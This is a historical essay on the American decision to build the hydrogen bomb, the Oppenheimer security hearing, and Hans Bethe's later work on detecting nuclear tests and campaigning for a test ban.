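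The commission asked the GAC whether it was doing everything it should for the country's defence. In particular, it asked whether the nation would use the Super and what the weapon would be worth compared with atomic bombs. The committee met on 29 and 30 October and heard from generals, diplomats and physicists, including Bethe. The chemist Glenn Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report, was the only member absent.

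### Refusing one weapon and asking for more of the others

The General Advisory Committee (1949) began its report, which stayed secret until 1974, with ways to strengthen the arsenal. It was not satisfied that the country was making enough fissionable material, and it told the commission not to dismiss new plants merely because they were expensive. It called for "an intensification of efforts to make atomic weapons available for tactical purposes", meaning battlefield use. It also wanted reactors that could produce several military materials, including tritium, a form of hydrogen. It strongly supported the booster, an atomic bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to burn its main explosive more efficiently.

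York stresses these passages because people often said later that Oppenheimer and his colleagues had opposed nuclear weapons in general, although the Super was the only one the committee opposed. They did find nuclear weapons repugnant and had worked for an international agency that might eventually abolish them. But they thought the country needed a large and varied stock of atomic bombs until such an agency existed, and Oppenheimer kept promoting tactical weapons for as long as he had a clearance.

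The second part of the report covered the technical prospects. Designers would need tritium to help ignite the deuterium. They could learn whether a design worked only through a full explosion, and they might need many such tests. Still, the committee thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Critics later accused Oppenheimer of understating the weapon's prospects to serve his moral objections, but this forecast is good evidence against that charge. The majority sounded more pessimistic in its own annex, however, writing that it was "by no means certain" that anyone could develop the weapon at all.

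All eight members opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about how firmly the United States should commit itself to not developing the weapon. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wanted the commitment to be unqualified. In an annex that Conant drafted, they wrote that using a Super would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, that it might become "a weapon of genocide", and that it "should never be produced". They argued that if the Russians built one anyway, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate means of reprisal. They also thought that by holding back, the United States could set an example and put some limits on "the totality of war".

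In a separate annex, Fermi and Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light." They wanted the President to tell the world that beginning to develop it was wrong, and at the same time to invite other countries to pledge not to build one. They did not think the pledge needed inspectors, because another power would have to test its weapon and the United States could probably detect the test from outside. If a country cheated, the United States would still have its stockpile of atomic bombs.

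Both annexes contain a good argument that the United States could safely hold back, which does not depend on Soviet goodwill. The majority's hope that an American example would restrain Moscow was much weaker, and its annex gives no reason for it. If Truman had followed the whole report, Soviet observers would have heard the Americans renounce one weapon while expanding their uranium plants, building reactors that could make tritium and testing a bomb containing fusion fuel. The majority wanted the commission's contractors to understand that the new reactors were not a step towards the Super, but it suggested no way of convincing the Russians.

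### Truman decides in seven minutes

The commissioners were divided too. The commission's chairman, Lilienthal, sent Truman the memorandum *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), in which he, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the weapon at that time. Smyth argued that a refusal would be a gesture of good faith and easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. Gordon Dean thought that announcing a refusal would "have no good effect on the Kremlin" and might give the Soviet Union a monopoly. He and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow through secret diplomatic channels first, and to build the Super if that failed. The order of these steps was closer to Bohr's 1944 plan than anything the majority proposed, but Bohr would have offered openness and had not suggested a threat.

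Truman referred the question to Lilienthal, to Dean Acheson, who was now Secretary of State, and to the Secretary of Defense. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed what happened in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not understand why they expected the Russians to follow an American example. In a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, the three men recommended that Truman go ahead. He asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case "we have no choice". He told the public that he had directed the commission to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March he ordered an all-out effort. By then Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying, which helped the advocates of the Super.

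Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between his two options but should have had a third. The Fermi-Rabi pledge was very nearly a ban on thermonuclear tests. Neither country could be sure it had the weapon without testing it, and each could detect the other's large tests from outside its territory. Such a ban would not have required Stalin to admit the foreign inspectors he had objected to in 1946, and it would have given Truman an answer to his question about whether the Russians could build the weapon. Nobody appears to have asked Fermi or Rabi to develop the idea, and Acheson appears never to have studied it.

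Part of the trouble was that Oppenheimer and his colleagues were insiders. They had access to the people making the decision, but in return they had promised complete secrecy. They kept to the rules while the Super's supporters lobbied the Pentagon, Congress and the White House, and Rabi later regretted that they had. Oppenheimer also told the diplomat George Kennan that autumn that any arms-control plan less strict than the existing American one would cause too much argument inside the government to be ready in time. Bundy wonders whether Oppenheimer chose flat opposition because he thought only a blunt position would work. The choice was sudden, since on 21 October he had still regarded exploring the Super as unavoidable.

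### Why opponents joined the work

The design Truman had committed the country to did not work. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) explain why in *The H-Bomb*, drawing on a secret history that Bethe wrote in 1952. Teller's "classical Super" was essentially a cylinder of liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb at one end. In 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated that igniting it would take far more tritium than Teller had assumed. This was a serious drawback because the neutrons that make one kilogram of tritium could instead make about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Ulam and Fermi then found that even if the deuterium ignited, the reaction would probably lose heat faster than it produced it and die out.

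Early in 1951 Ulam suggested using the shock from an atomic bomb to compress a separate charge of fuel. Teller proposed compressing it with the bomb's radiation instead. Highly compressed deuterium retains its energy better and needs much less tritium. The two-stage design, known as the Teller-Ulam design, became the basis of the hydrogen bomb.

Oppenheimer now supported the technical work. At his 1954 hearing he described the 1949 programme as a tortured thing that did not make much technical sense, so one could argue against wanting the bomb even if it could be built. He said the 1951 version was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", and that the remaining questions were the military, political and humane ones of what to do with the bomb once the country had it. His explanation is frank but odd, because if a weapon might become an instrument of genocide, a better design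 makes the objection to it more urgent.

Galison and Bernstein follow the scientists from 1942 onwards and argue that they did not form two fixed camps, as the usual story has it. This makes Oppenheimer's reversal less surprising. He and Fermi endorsed the Super during the war, opposed it on moral grounds late in 1945, supported work on it again from 1947, and opposed it again in October 1949. Lawrence opposed it in 1945 and campaigned for it in 1949. Teller was the most consistent of the main participants. In May 1945 Conant urged the government to back all-out research on the "super-duper" and, with equal priority, to push for an international commission on armaments.

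On this account, the scientists were mostly responding to events, such as the end of the war or the Soviet test, and an opponent of the hydrogen bomb could start working on it without thinking that he had betrayed a principle. Fermi had reluctantly concluded that America must develop the weapon if the Soviets did. A few months after calling it evil, he and Ulam were calculating whether its fuel would burn. Bethe returned to the problem in the summer of 1950 hoping to prove that a hydrogen bomb was impossible, which he thought would make the country safest. Once the new design made such a proof unlikely, he wanted the United States to have the bomb first. Other physicists refused to take part.

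A Soviet analyst who had read the GAC's report would therefore have made a poor forecast by expecting its signers to stay away from the Super. Their moral objections seem to have been sincere, but did not determine what they would do once the President had decided to pursue the weapon and a rival was presumably working on one too.

### The attempt to postpone the first test

Oppenheimer's new support for the technical work did not mean that he wanted a test as soon as possible. In April 1952 the State Department set up a panel of consultants on disarmament. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list the members as Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, John Dickey of Dartmouth College and Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment. At a private meeting on 6 May they made Oppenheimer chairman and decided to seek Bundy as secretary.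 According to the department's *Memorandum for the Files* (1952), they also widened their task to ask whether serious work on disarmament could improve American security at all. Oppenheimer thought it might well not.

The panel advised the government not to carry out the first full test of the Teller-Ulam design, which Los Alamos was preparing for 1 November 1952, three days before the presidential election.

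Bush made the case most forcefully. He believed the only agreement the Russians might accept was a simple one to make no more tests. It would be self-policing, since any violation would be detectable at once. The agreement also had to come before the first explosion, because a country that had already proved its design would have much less to give up. This was the Fermi-Rabi proposal with a clearer idea of how it would work. Bush privately took it as far as Acheson, who would not try to stop a programme with so much technical and political momentum. Truman separately rejected a suggestion that he wait until after the election, because he thought that would let politics affect national security.

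The panel also feared helping the Soviet bomb programme. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters debris around the world. Bush knew how much could be learned from it because he had chaired the group that reviewed debris from the 1949 Soviet test. Bethe later told Hirsch and Mathews that a competent laboratory could have worked out from the American debris that the fuel had been strongly compressed. He thought this was probably how the Russians found the right approach, though he could not prove it.

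Soviet records give this theory little support. *The Race Accelerates*, a history by Goncharov, one of the designers of the Soviet bomb, notes that Andrei Sakharov, the physicist whose ideas shaped the Soviet weapons, had thought in January 1949 of compressing the fuel with an atomic explosion. His team lacked the idea of using radiation to do it, and a memorandum Sakharov co-wrote in January 1954, more than a year after the American test, still relied on hot gases. If the Soviets did analyse the debris, they apparently did not get the idea of using radiation from it.

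By September the panel was unsure whether to submit a report at all. A note in the Truman Library (1952) records its worry that a journalist would get hold of the report. The test, called Mike, went ahead on schedule and released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT, about 1,000 times as much as the first atomic bombs. The device weighed about 80 tons, and no aircraft could have carried it. Officials had expected to need about eighteen more months to stockpile weapons.

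### The hearing

The Eisenhower administration suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953. A three-man board under Gordon Gray heard his case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Many of the charges concerned his past associations with Communists, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and slowed its development, even after Truman's decision. His advice to postpone the Mike test also counted against him.

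When Oppenheimer said that he had opposed only a crash programme and only at that time, Roger Robb, who questioned witnesses for the commission, read him the line from the GAC report about the Super never being produced. Oppenheimer conceded that the report's annex had opposed the programme itself. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* includes a transcript of a more damaging exchange. Oppenheimer testified that Seaborg had not given his views before the October meeting, and Robb then produced a letter Seaborg had written two weeks before it, reluctantly leaning towards going ahead. Oppenheimer had to admit that his testimony was untrue, though he said he had forgotten the letter. These exchanges damaged his credibility but did not establish that he had delayed anything.

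In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bethe denied that there had been any delay in developing the hydrogen bomb. He said there was no clear technical programme to follow when Truman gave his order, and the existing plan looked less and less promising over the next year. More people would not have helped, he said, because they would have worked on the wrong things. Progress began with Teller's discovery in 1951, which Bethe called "a stroke of genius" of a kind nobody can plan. He also testified that Oppenheimer would not discuss policy with him after Truman's decision, because the President had told the GAC not to. This made it harder to portray Oppenheimer as the organiser of the scientists' public criticism in 1950, some of which Bethe had led.

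Teller was more modest about his own idea. In testimony that *"Different minds" in the H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) sets beside Bethe's, he said it was neither a great achievement nor a brilliant one and "just had to be done". He suggested that if Los Alamos had kept people like Fermi and Bethe on the problem after the war, one of them would probably have found an answer sooner. Each man's view of the discovery suited his view of Oppenheimer. Nobody could have hurried a stroke of genius, but if the discovery needed only steady work by good people, those who had discouraged that work had delayed the country's hydrogen bomb.

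Neither account proves much about what more effort would have achieved, but the charge against Oppenheimer was still weak. The GAC's advice delayed the decision by three months at most, and the laboratory spent the following year pursuing a design that could not succeed. The argument that somebody wasted time before 1950 is stronger. Bethe later said the calculations that ruled out the classical Super could have been done earlier, since the data already existed. Ruling it out sooner might have led to an earlier search for an alternative. But this was largely a criticism of Teller, who had urged a national programme on the basis of incomplete calculations.

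The board found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended by two votes to one against restoring his clearance. The commission, now chaired by Strauss, agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, with Smyth dissenting. It based its decision on his character and associations rather than on his advice about the hydrogen bomb. (The Secretary of Energy vacated the decision in 2022.)

Gray also said that opposing the hydrogen bomb was not in itself a reason to exclude someone, but he wanted advisers to have a genuine conviction that the country needed "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". Bundy remarks that President Eisenhower would have failed that test. Oppenheimer's support for other weapons did not protect him. The Air Force disliked his interest in tactical bombs and air defence because both competed with its strategic bombers for money and fissionable material. He had tried to keep his influence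 by supporting some weapons while arguing against others, but both positions made him enemies.

### Would it have been safe to wait?

Strauss believed that the United States had escaped disaster by months. The Soviet Union exploded its first thermonuclear device in August 1953, less than ten months after Mike, so if the United States had followed Oppenheimer's advice, it might have had no comparable weapon. Strauss's conclusion depends on which American and Soviet tests one compares.

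| Date | Country | Device | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first two-stage device, too heavy to deliver | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | King, a large atomic bomb with no fusion stage | 500 kilotons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Layer Cake", a single-stage bomb with some fusion fuel | 400 kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a two-stage device that designers could readily adapt for aircraft | 15 megatons |
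| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet two-stage bomb, dropped from an aircraft | Over 1 megaton |

Unlike Mike, the Layer Cake was a practical weapon, but designers could not make it arbitrarily powerful. It was less powerful than King, an American fission bomb. The Soviets tested their equivalent of Mike in November 1955, three years after the Americans tested Mike.

York used these dates to work out what might have happened if Truman had taken the GAC's advice. He assumed that the Soviets would go ahead despite American restraint, and that the United States would keep improving its atomic bombs and testing the booster. In August 1953 the Americans would have detected the Layer Cake, recognised that it was partly thermonuclear and started their own crash programme. If that programme had taken as long as the real one, they would have tested a two-stage device by April 1956. York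 expected it to go faster, because by 1953 they would have had better computers, experimental results from the booster and broader political support. He put the American test between September 1955 and April 1956.

In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested their own two-stage bomb in November 1955. The two countries would then have been within a few months of each other, a gap that would have mattered little because it takes years to turn a first test into a large stock of weapons. The United States also had more factories and far more atomic bombs. In the case York thought most probable, the Soviets would have taken until 1957 or 1958, because no American test would have shown them that a much better design existed.

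Goncharov's history strengthens this last point. A month after Mike, Lavrenty Beria ordered every effort to be put into the Layer Cake. After news of Bravo, Soviet scientists concluded that the Americans must have found an efficient method. They had just given up on their version of the classical Super, and a two-stage design was the only possibility left. In March and April 1954, they discovered how to make one work. They might well have discovered this without Mike and Bravo, but probably later.

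Sakharov joined the weapons installation in March 1950. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin's circle would have seen any American move to abandon or suspend work on the hydrogen bomb as either a clever feint or plain stupidity. Either way, they would "avoid the trap and immediately take advantage of the enemy's stupidity". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) reports that he also dismissed the Fermi-Rabi proposal. *Sakharov in His Own Words*, a review of the memoirs by his friends Eisenhower and Sagdeev, observes that he felt closer to Teller than to Oppenheimer, which embarrassed many of his admirers.

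Sakharov's judgement deserves weight because he knew the Soviet programme from inside and, by the time he wrote, had no wish to flatter its leaders. But in 1950 he was a young physicist, not one of Stalin's advisers, and he was describing how Soviet leaders would probably have reacted to an offer they never received. The belief was also a comfortable one for him, because he had built the bomb and still thought he had been right to do so.

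Goncharov found that Soviet scientists had recommendations for a hydrogen bomb programme ready by mid-1949, but the leadership held off deciding until Truman's announcement. A high-level committee took up the matter within four days, and the government ordered the work on 26 February 1950. The Soviet leadership was therefore watching what the Americans did, but that does not mean it would have refrained if they had. Stalin had ordered scientists to examine the idea in 1948, and the leadership may have delayed approving an expensive project without being willing to give it up.

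York and Sakharov disagree less than they appear to. Sakharov believed that the Soviets would have kept working on the hydrogen bomb even if the United States had held back. York assumed the same, and argued that the United States would still have been safe. He thought American restraint had much less than an even chance of leading to an agreement, but that the possible benefit was worth a small risk. If both men were right, the GAC was wrong to hope that Stalin would follow an American example, but the United States could have set one safely, as the committee believed. A Soviet leader who wanted to exploit American restraint would eventually have had to test a large weapon, and the Americans would have detected the test and started work on a weapon of their own.

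The greater risk would have been to a President who agreed to wait. Bundy finds York's argument "persuasive technically, but not politically". In August 1953 the public would have learned that the Soviet Union had exploded a thermonuclear device and that the United States had chosen not to build one. The Soviet device was smaller than King, but that would have reassured few voters.

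## Hans Bethe's weapons work and test-ban advocacy, 1950 to 1997

Before he testified for Oppenheimer in 1954, Bethe had publicly opposed the hydrogen bomb and then helped to design it. He is the clearest example of a scientist who worked on nuclear weapons while urging arms control, because he held that position for four decades and talked frankly about his reasons.

Bethe at first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb. He described the decision in a long interview, *Hans Bethe* (Weiner, 1972). In October 1949, when Teller was recruiting for a crash programme, Bethe discussed it with the physicists Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek, who both advised him to stay out. Lewis Strauss later offered to make up any difference in salary. Bethe tried without success to explain to him that money was not his objection.

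### The case against the bomb

On 4 February 1950, four days after Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, Bethe and eleven other physicists asked the United States to pledge never to use the weapon first. They spoke to the press during a physics meeting in New York, but the Klaus Fuchs spy case dominated the newspapers.

Bethe then wrote an article for *Scientific American*. The Atomic Energy Commission saw an advance copy, ordered the magazine to stop publication and threatened to go to court. The publisher, Gerard Piel, destroyed the printing plates and made new ones without several technical statements, which Bethe had thought harmless.

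Bethe's moral argument survived in *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, 1950), the version that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* ran that April. He estimated that one bomb a thousand times as powerful as Hiroshima's would flatten almost every building within ten miles. He wrote that Americans had little quarrel with the Soviet Union's professed aim of a decent life for everyone but objected to its methods, so they would ruin their own case by adopting "means that can only be termed mass slaughter". He also thought the weapon would weaken the United States militarily, because the country had more large cities than the Soviet Union and many of them were within reach of submarines.

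Bethe thought the only valid reason for building the bomb was to deter the Soviet Union from using its own. This left him some room to change his mind. He also warned that American decisions influenced Soviet ones, and that Truman's announcement might have prompted Moscow to start a programme or speed one up.

### Back to Los Alamos

Bethe had been a consultant at Los Alamos since 1947, and he went there in the summer of 1950 intending to work only on fission weapons. The Korean War, which had just begun, drew him into hydrogen bomb research, because he feared that the Soviet Union might attack in Europe as well. Ulam's calculations also drew him in, because they suggested that Teller's design would fail, and Bethe had George Bell, one of his best graduate students, help him show why. In January 1951 he was still arguing against the hydrogen bomb inside the laboratory.

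The Teller-Ulam design ended this effort within months. In *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)* (Sherwin, 1982), Bethe recalled presenting the new idea to the General Advisory Committee at Princeton in June 1951, because Teller thought Oppenheimer and Rabi would take it better from him. Bethe's known opposition to the hydrogen bomb made him a persuasive advocate for the design.

Bethe spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos on the calculations for the Mike test. He told Weiner that he was still pleased whenever something suggested the device might fail. In May, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), he wrote a memorandum rebutting the charge that the programme had gone more slowly than was technically feasible. But Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Weekly Document* (2012) also describes a private letter in which he asked Gordon Dean, the commission's chairman, to postpone the test. Bethe expected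 news of so large an explosion to leak and wanted it kept out of the election, preferably by waiting until 15 November. He later said that he had also hoped for one more approach to the Russians. Others asked for a delay too, but none was granted.

### Three reasons for building it

Hoping to prove the hydrogen bomb impossible was a respectable reason for Bethe to start work on it, but a weak plan, because he could only rule out designs that somebody had already thought of. Each demonstration that the old design would fail also gave the bomb's supporters more reason to look for another.

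Bethe's second reason, quoted in *In Memoriam* (Garwin and von Hippel, 2005), was that if he did not work on the bomb, "somebody else would". This was probably true of American physicists. Los Alamos had a strong permanent staff, and Bethe thought the work was in good hands without further recruits. But if others could do the work, the laboratory did not need him either, and he was free to refuse.

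Bethe was also concerned that Soviet physicists could find the new design independently, because once he had seen it he thought it very likely to work. They did find it, but only in early 1954. Physics Today (1996) finds that this history supports another of Bethe's claims, that the information from Fuchs had not given them a workable hydrogen bomb. His fear of a Soviet weapon was therefore sound, though the danger was less immediate than he had reason to assume. His own 1950 article complicates the argument, because if the Soviet programme was partly a response to the American one, the Americans made it more likely that another country would build the bomb by building it first.

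Bethe's third reason was that by staying around Los Alamos he might be "a force for disarmament". But staying immediately took him out of the public debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which he made no further statement after the 1950 article. He could still say that he disliked the weapon, but he could not discuss the technical developments that mattered. Whether staying was worth this restriction depends on what he did with his access later in the decade.

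Bethe was never comfortable with his decision to work on the hydrogen bomb. *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005) quotes the end of a classified history he wrote in 1954, where he still called the bomb's development "a calamity" and still thought the government should have explored an agreement with Russia first. He wrote that once the government had decided to go ahead, he had cooperated as well as he could. Years later, he said his reasoning had seemed logical, "but sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist."

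### From bomb debris to a test ban

In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested its Layer Cake bomb, and Bethe helped Los Alamos work out the design from the radioactive debris. He then served for almost twenty years on a government committee that analysed foreign tests. He learned from this work how much the United States could detect from outside Soviet territory, which anyone proposing a test ban would need to know.

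He told Weiner that scientists needed such close technical knowledge to be effective in advising officials or addressing the public. His career partly supports this claim. He had the expertise because he kept going to Los Alamos, but he had been going there since 1947 to work on fission weapons. He might well have joined the debris analysis without working on the hydrogen bomb.

In 1956 Bethe joined what was soon called the President's Science Advisory Committee. Few people in government paid it much attention until the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. Eisenhower then gave the committee direct access to him. It set up a disarmament panel that winter, and at the panel's first session Bethe proposed a study of a test ban. Eisenhower approved the study, and Bethe chaired the interagency group that carried it out.

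The members from Los Alamos mostly favoured a ban, and those from Livermore mostly opposed one. Two Defense Department representatives seemed to agree with the report but then refused to sign it. The State Department later printed what is apparently the group's report. It recommends about thirty extra monitoring stations and widespread air sampling. The group thought that, with these measures, the Soviet Union could not improve its weapons much by secret testing without a high risk of detection, except at small yields.

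The group also thought it "undesirable" to stop testing before the United States had finished its next test series, Hardtack. Jacobson and Stein confirm in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966) that Bethe agreed. The Soviet Union had just finished a test series and announced that it would stop testing. Soviet officials could therefore see that Washington's leading advocate of a test ban supported more American tests before a ban.

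Bethe presented the findings to the National Security Council in early April 1958. The council spent about forty minutes on how a ban would affect the military balance and five minutes on how to detect violations. Later that month Eisenhower proposed that experts from both sides study detection. The State Department drafted his letter without consulting the Defense Department or the commission, partly to blunt the Soviet advantage in propaganda. Khrushchev accepted on 9 May, which surprised most American officials. Bethe thought it lucky that his group had finished in time for Eisenhower to respond, but the response also depended on the work itself, which Bethe had started.

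### The experts meet in Geneva

The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958. The three American delegates were all scientists. Dulles, the Secretary of State, described their task as "a purely scientific technical job" and gave them almost no political instructions. The geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov chaired the Soviet panel, which included the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov, who had signed the reply to Einstein in 1947, and a senior diplomat, Semen Tsarapkin. Opponents of a ban had objected to making Bethe a delegate, so he attended as an adviser.

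The experts agreed on a worldwide network of 180 stations and concluded that it could detect underground tests above five kilotons. But politics still influenced the technical judgments. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who worked with Bethe on the later talks, recalled in *An Episode among the Many Contributions of Hans Bethe to Physics* (Panofsky, 2005) that when the two sides disagreed on technical questions, Soviet scientists nearly always rated the detection methods more highly than the Americans did. This suited the Soviet government, which wanted few inspectors on its territory.

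Formal negotiations began that autumn, and Bethe attended the first three weeks. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records his briefing afterwards to Christian Herter, the Under Secretary of State. Bethe told Herter that Fedorov had said privately that governments should be free to leave the treaty if the control system was not working, which was not the official Soviet position. This is good evidence that a senior Soviet scientist would speak to Bethe more freely than he could in the conference room. Fedorov may well have expected Bethe to pass the remark on.

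Bethe also told Herter that a ban would favour the United States. He said American scientists understood the inner workings of their weapons better, so they could make more progress without tests, and they already had something of "every type in every yield". Bethe sincerely supported a ban and may have chosen this argument to suit Herter, but a Soviet official reading the memorandum would have seen him say that a ban would help preserve the American lead.

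### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Detecting an underground test means distinguishing its vibrations from those of hundreds of earthquakes. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward on every side, so the first movement to reach any seismograph is a push away from the source. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, so the first movement is a push in some directions and a pull in others. The event was therefore probably an earthquake if even one station records a pull, but it may have been a bomb if every station records a push.

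The ground is never still, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Goal of Peace* explains that this background noise can hide the first movement unless the explosion is large or the stations are close together. In 1958 the experts also had data from only one deep underground test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier shot in Nevada the previous September. A station in Alaska, about 2,350 miles away, recorded it, but Jacobson and Stein note that the staff might have missed the signal if the government had not announced the test in advance.

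Only radioactive debris could prove that a suspicious event was a nuclear test, so inspectors would have to visit the site and drill for it. After the Rainier test, investigators took more than two months to find debris, even though they knew exactly where the bomb had gone off. The negotiators would have to agree on how many visits foreign inspectors could make each year.

American underground tests in the autumn of 1958 led some scientists to suspect that the network would miss larger explosions than the experts had thought. Opponents of a ban then found a way to hide even larger explosions.

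### The big hole

A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and cracks the surrounding rock and sends out a strong seismic wave. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation and an associate of Teller, proposed exploding the bomb in a huge cavity instead. The hot gas would spread out before it pressed on the walls. If the cavity was big enough, the pressure on the walls would be too low to crack the rock, which would flex slightly and spring back. Much less of the bomb's energy would travel through the ground.

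Garwin and Gottfried estimated that setting off a bomb in a large cavity could reduce its seismic signal by up to a factor of 70. Teller and his colleagues argued that a cavity 1,000 feet across could muffle a 300-kiloton explosion. At a reduction of 70, that explosion would look like one of about four kilotons, just below the detection limit of the network that the experts had designed.

In *Scientific Aspects of The Nuclear Test Ban* (Press), the seismologist Frank Press, a member of the American delegation in 1959, estimated that excavating such a cavity for just five kilotons would cost between 5 and 20 million dollars and take about two years. With the methods available, the diggers would also need a thick bed of salt, which they could dissolve with hot water. A 300-kiloton bomb would need about sixty times the volume. Intelligence agencies would have a good chance, but no guarantee,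 of noticing excavation on that scale.

Bethe was sceptical until his own analysis showed that the theory was correct in principle. *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, an appendix he wrote with Harold Brown of Livermore, had already treated underground testing as a serious loophole and warned that it might be the most effective way to conceal a test.

### What the Soviet delegates heard

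The President's science advisers decided that the Americans had to tell the Soviets about the theory, since it would become public anyway and American credibility would suffer if they had kept silent. Soviet negotiators did not want to reopen the technical discussions and held that the experts' report of 1958 was the agreed basis for a treaty. Bethe had told Herter that both governments treated the report as "sacred". The Soviets eventually gave way, and in November 1959 Bethe returned to Geneva to explain how a government could evade the system he had helped to create.

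According to Panofsky, the delegation deliberately chose Bethe because he was a meticulous physicist and everyone knew he favoured a ban. The Americans hoped the Soviet scientists would therefore take the problem seriously without concluding that Washington wanted to wreck the talks. This was a sensible use of his reputation, since bad news about a treaty is more believable from a supporter than from an opponent.

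Bethe's presentation was only partly successful. Panofsky recalled that the Soviet delegation was "stunned". The theory seemed new to them, and they did not dispute the physics, but they asked whether the Americans had political motives for raising it. Bethe could vouch for the calculation but not for his government's reasons for sending him. The question was fair, because some of the people who had developed the theory did want to prevent a ban.

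Accounts of how the meeting ended conflict. Panofsky remembered agreement on the basic relation between a bomb's yield and its seismic signal, but Bethe told Weiner that the group finished with a split report. Panofsky was writing more than forty years later, and he and Bethe number the working groups differently. Bethe gave his account in 1972, closer to the event, and it fits better with the deadlock that followed.

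Neither man mentions any Soviet criticism of Bethe personally, so their accounts are not evidence that the episode ruined his standing. Soviet scientists did remain hostile to the subject. Press says that in May 1960 they surprised the Americans by supporting joint research on detection, and even accepted American nuclear explosions for the purpose if they could open each device first. But they refused any experiments with muffled explosions. They admitted that their objection was not scientific, and said it was immoral to look for better ways of hiding tests. The Americans replied that muffling would cast doubt on any treaty until somebody had studied it.

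Bethe tried to repair the damage by designing a network that could detect muffled explosions. It needed about 600 stations, most of them unmanned, and he presented it to a congressional hearing in the spring of 1960. He later called presenting it a great mistake, because the number made headlines and the ban looked hopeless. Press thought the proposal was sound but incompatible with the Soviet position. The Soviet government disliked the idea of a few foreign inspectors, so it was unlikely to accept hundreds of foreign instruments.

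Bethe also regretted conceding too much to Teller's side in meetings in Washington, where he had accepted some arguments that turned out to be false. His willingness to base his positions on the physics made him credible to both sides, but also useful to people who wanted no treaty.

### A treaty with a gap underground

After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960 and the talks broke down, Bethe decided he could do no more inside the government and made the case for a ban in the *Atlantic Monthly*. He said the article did no harm to his relations with Los Alamos or the science advisers. Some officers on the foreign-test committee were annoyed, but the committee needed his weapons expertise, which made it hard to dismiss him for speaking out.

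Negotiations resumed, but the Soviet Union went back to testing in September 1961. Time judged in *A Bang in Asia* that Khrushchev had decided against a treaty at least six months earlier, probably under pressure from generals who wanted small, refined weapons. In January 1962 Bethe, now an adviser to President Kennedy, spoke publicly against resuming American tests. He argued that weapons designers could learn very little from further tests, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Value Of A-Tests Much Exaggerated*. He thought the United States could safely cut its arsenal to a few hundred missiles that an enemy could not destroy. The United States resumed atmospheric testing that April.

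The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on inspections. In 1960 the Americans had asked for a few tens of inspections a year, and the Soviets had offered several. In the summer of 1963 the two countries settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. Jacobson and Stein describe it as the Cold War's first major arms control treaty between East and West. Garwin and Gottfried think it did little to slow the arms race, because both countries moved their tests underground.

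Bethe's part in this result was mixed. His group had shown that governments could monitor atmospheric tests fairly well, and he had proposed a separate test ban to Eisenhower when few others could. But he had also confirmed the theory that made an underground ban much harder to win support for. He later wrote that "insistence on 100 percent security actually impairs our security", and he would have accepted some risk of cheating to get a complete ban. In 1968 he and Richard Garwin published an article against missile defence, in which Bethe again drew on his secret advisory work.

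### Withholding skills

In 1995, fifty years after Hiroshima, Bethe issued an appeal at Los Alamos that Garwin and von Hippel reprint. He asked scientists everywhere to stop "creating, developing, improving and manufacturing further nuclear weapons", and said individuals could still influence events "by withholding their skills". He was relieved that nobody had used nuclear weapons since the war, and horrified that governments had built a hundred times more of them than he and his wartime colleagues had imagined.

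In 1951 he had told himself nearly the opposite, that withholding his own skills would change nothing. But the Cold War had since ended, the United States and Russia were dismantling weapons, and no rival was about to discover a new kind of bomb. Even by his old reasoning, there was much less need to keep up with rivals.

Bethe was asking scientists to refuse collectively. A single physicist who refuses to work on a bomb can expect a colleague or rival to take his place, but if every competent physicist refused, there would be no replacements. Bethe had no way to bring that about, and a government determined to build new weapons could still hire people who ignored him. He was also asking younger scientists to give up work that he had done himself, though his appeal covered only further weapons, not existing ones.

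In April 1997 he made a similar argument in a letter to President Clinton. He urged the United States to declare that it was no longer developing new weapons of mass destruction, and to stop funding experiments, computer simulations or even creative thinking aimed at new kinds of nuclear weapon. This proposal addressed the weakness in his 1995 appeal, at least within the United States. If the government stopped funding the work, a scientist who refused to do it would not have to worry that somebody else would do it instead.

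## Soviet weapons scientists, Pugwash and the missile-defence treaty, 1954 to 1972

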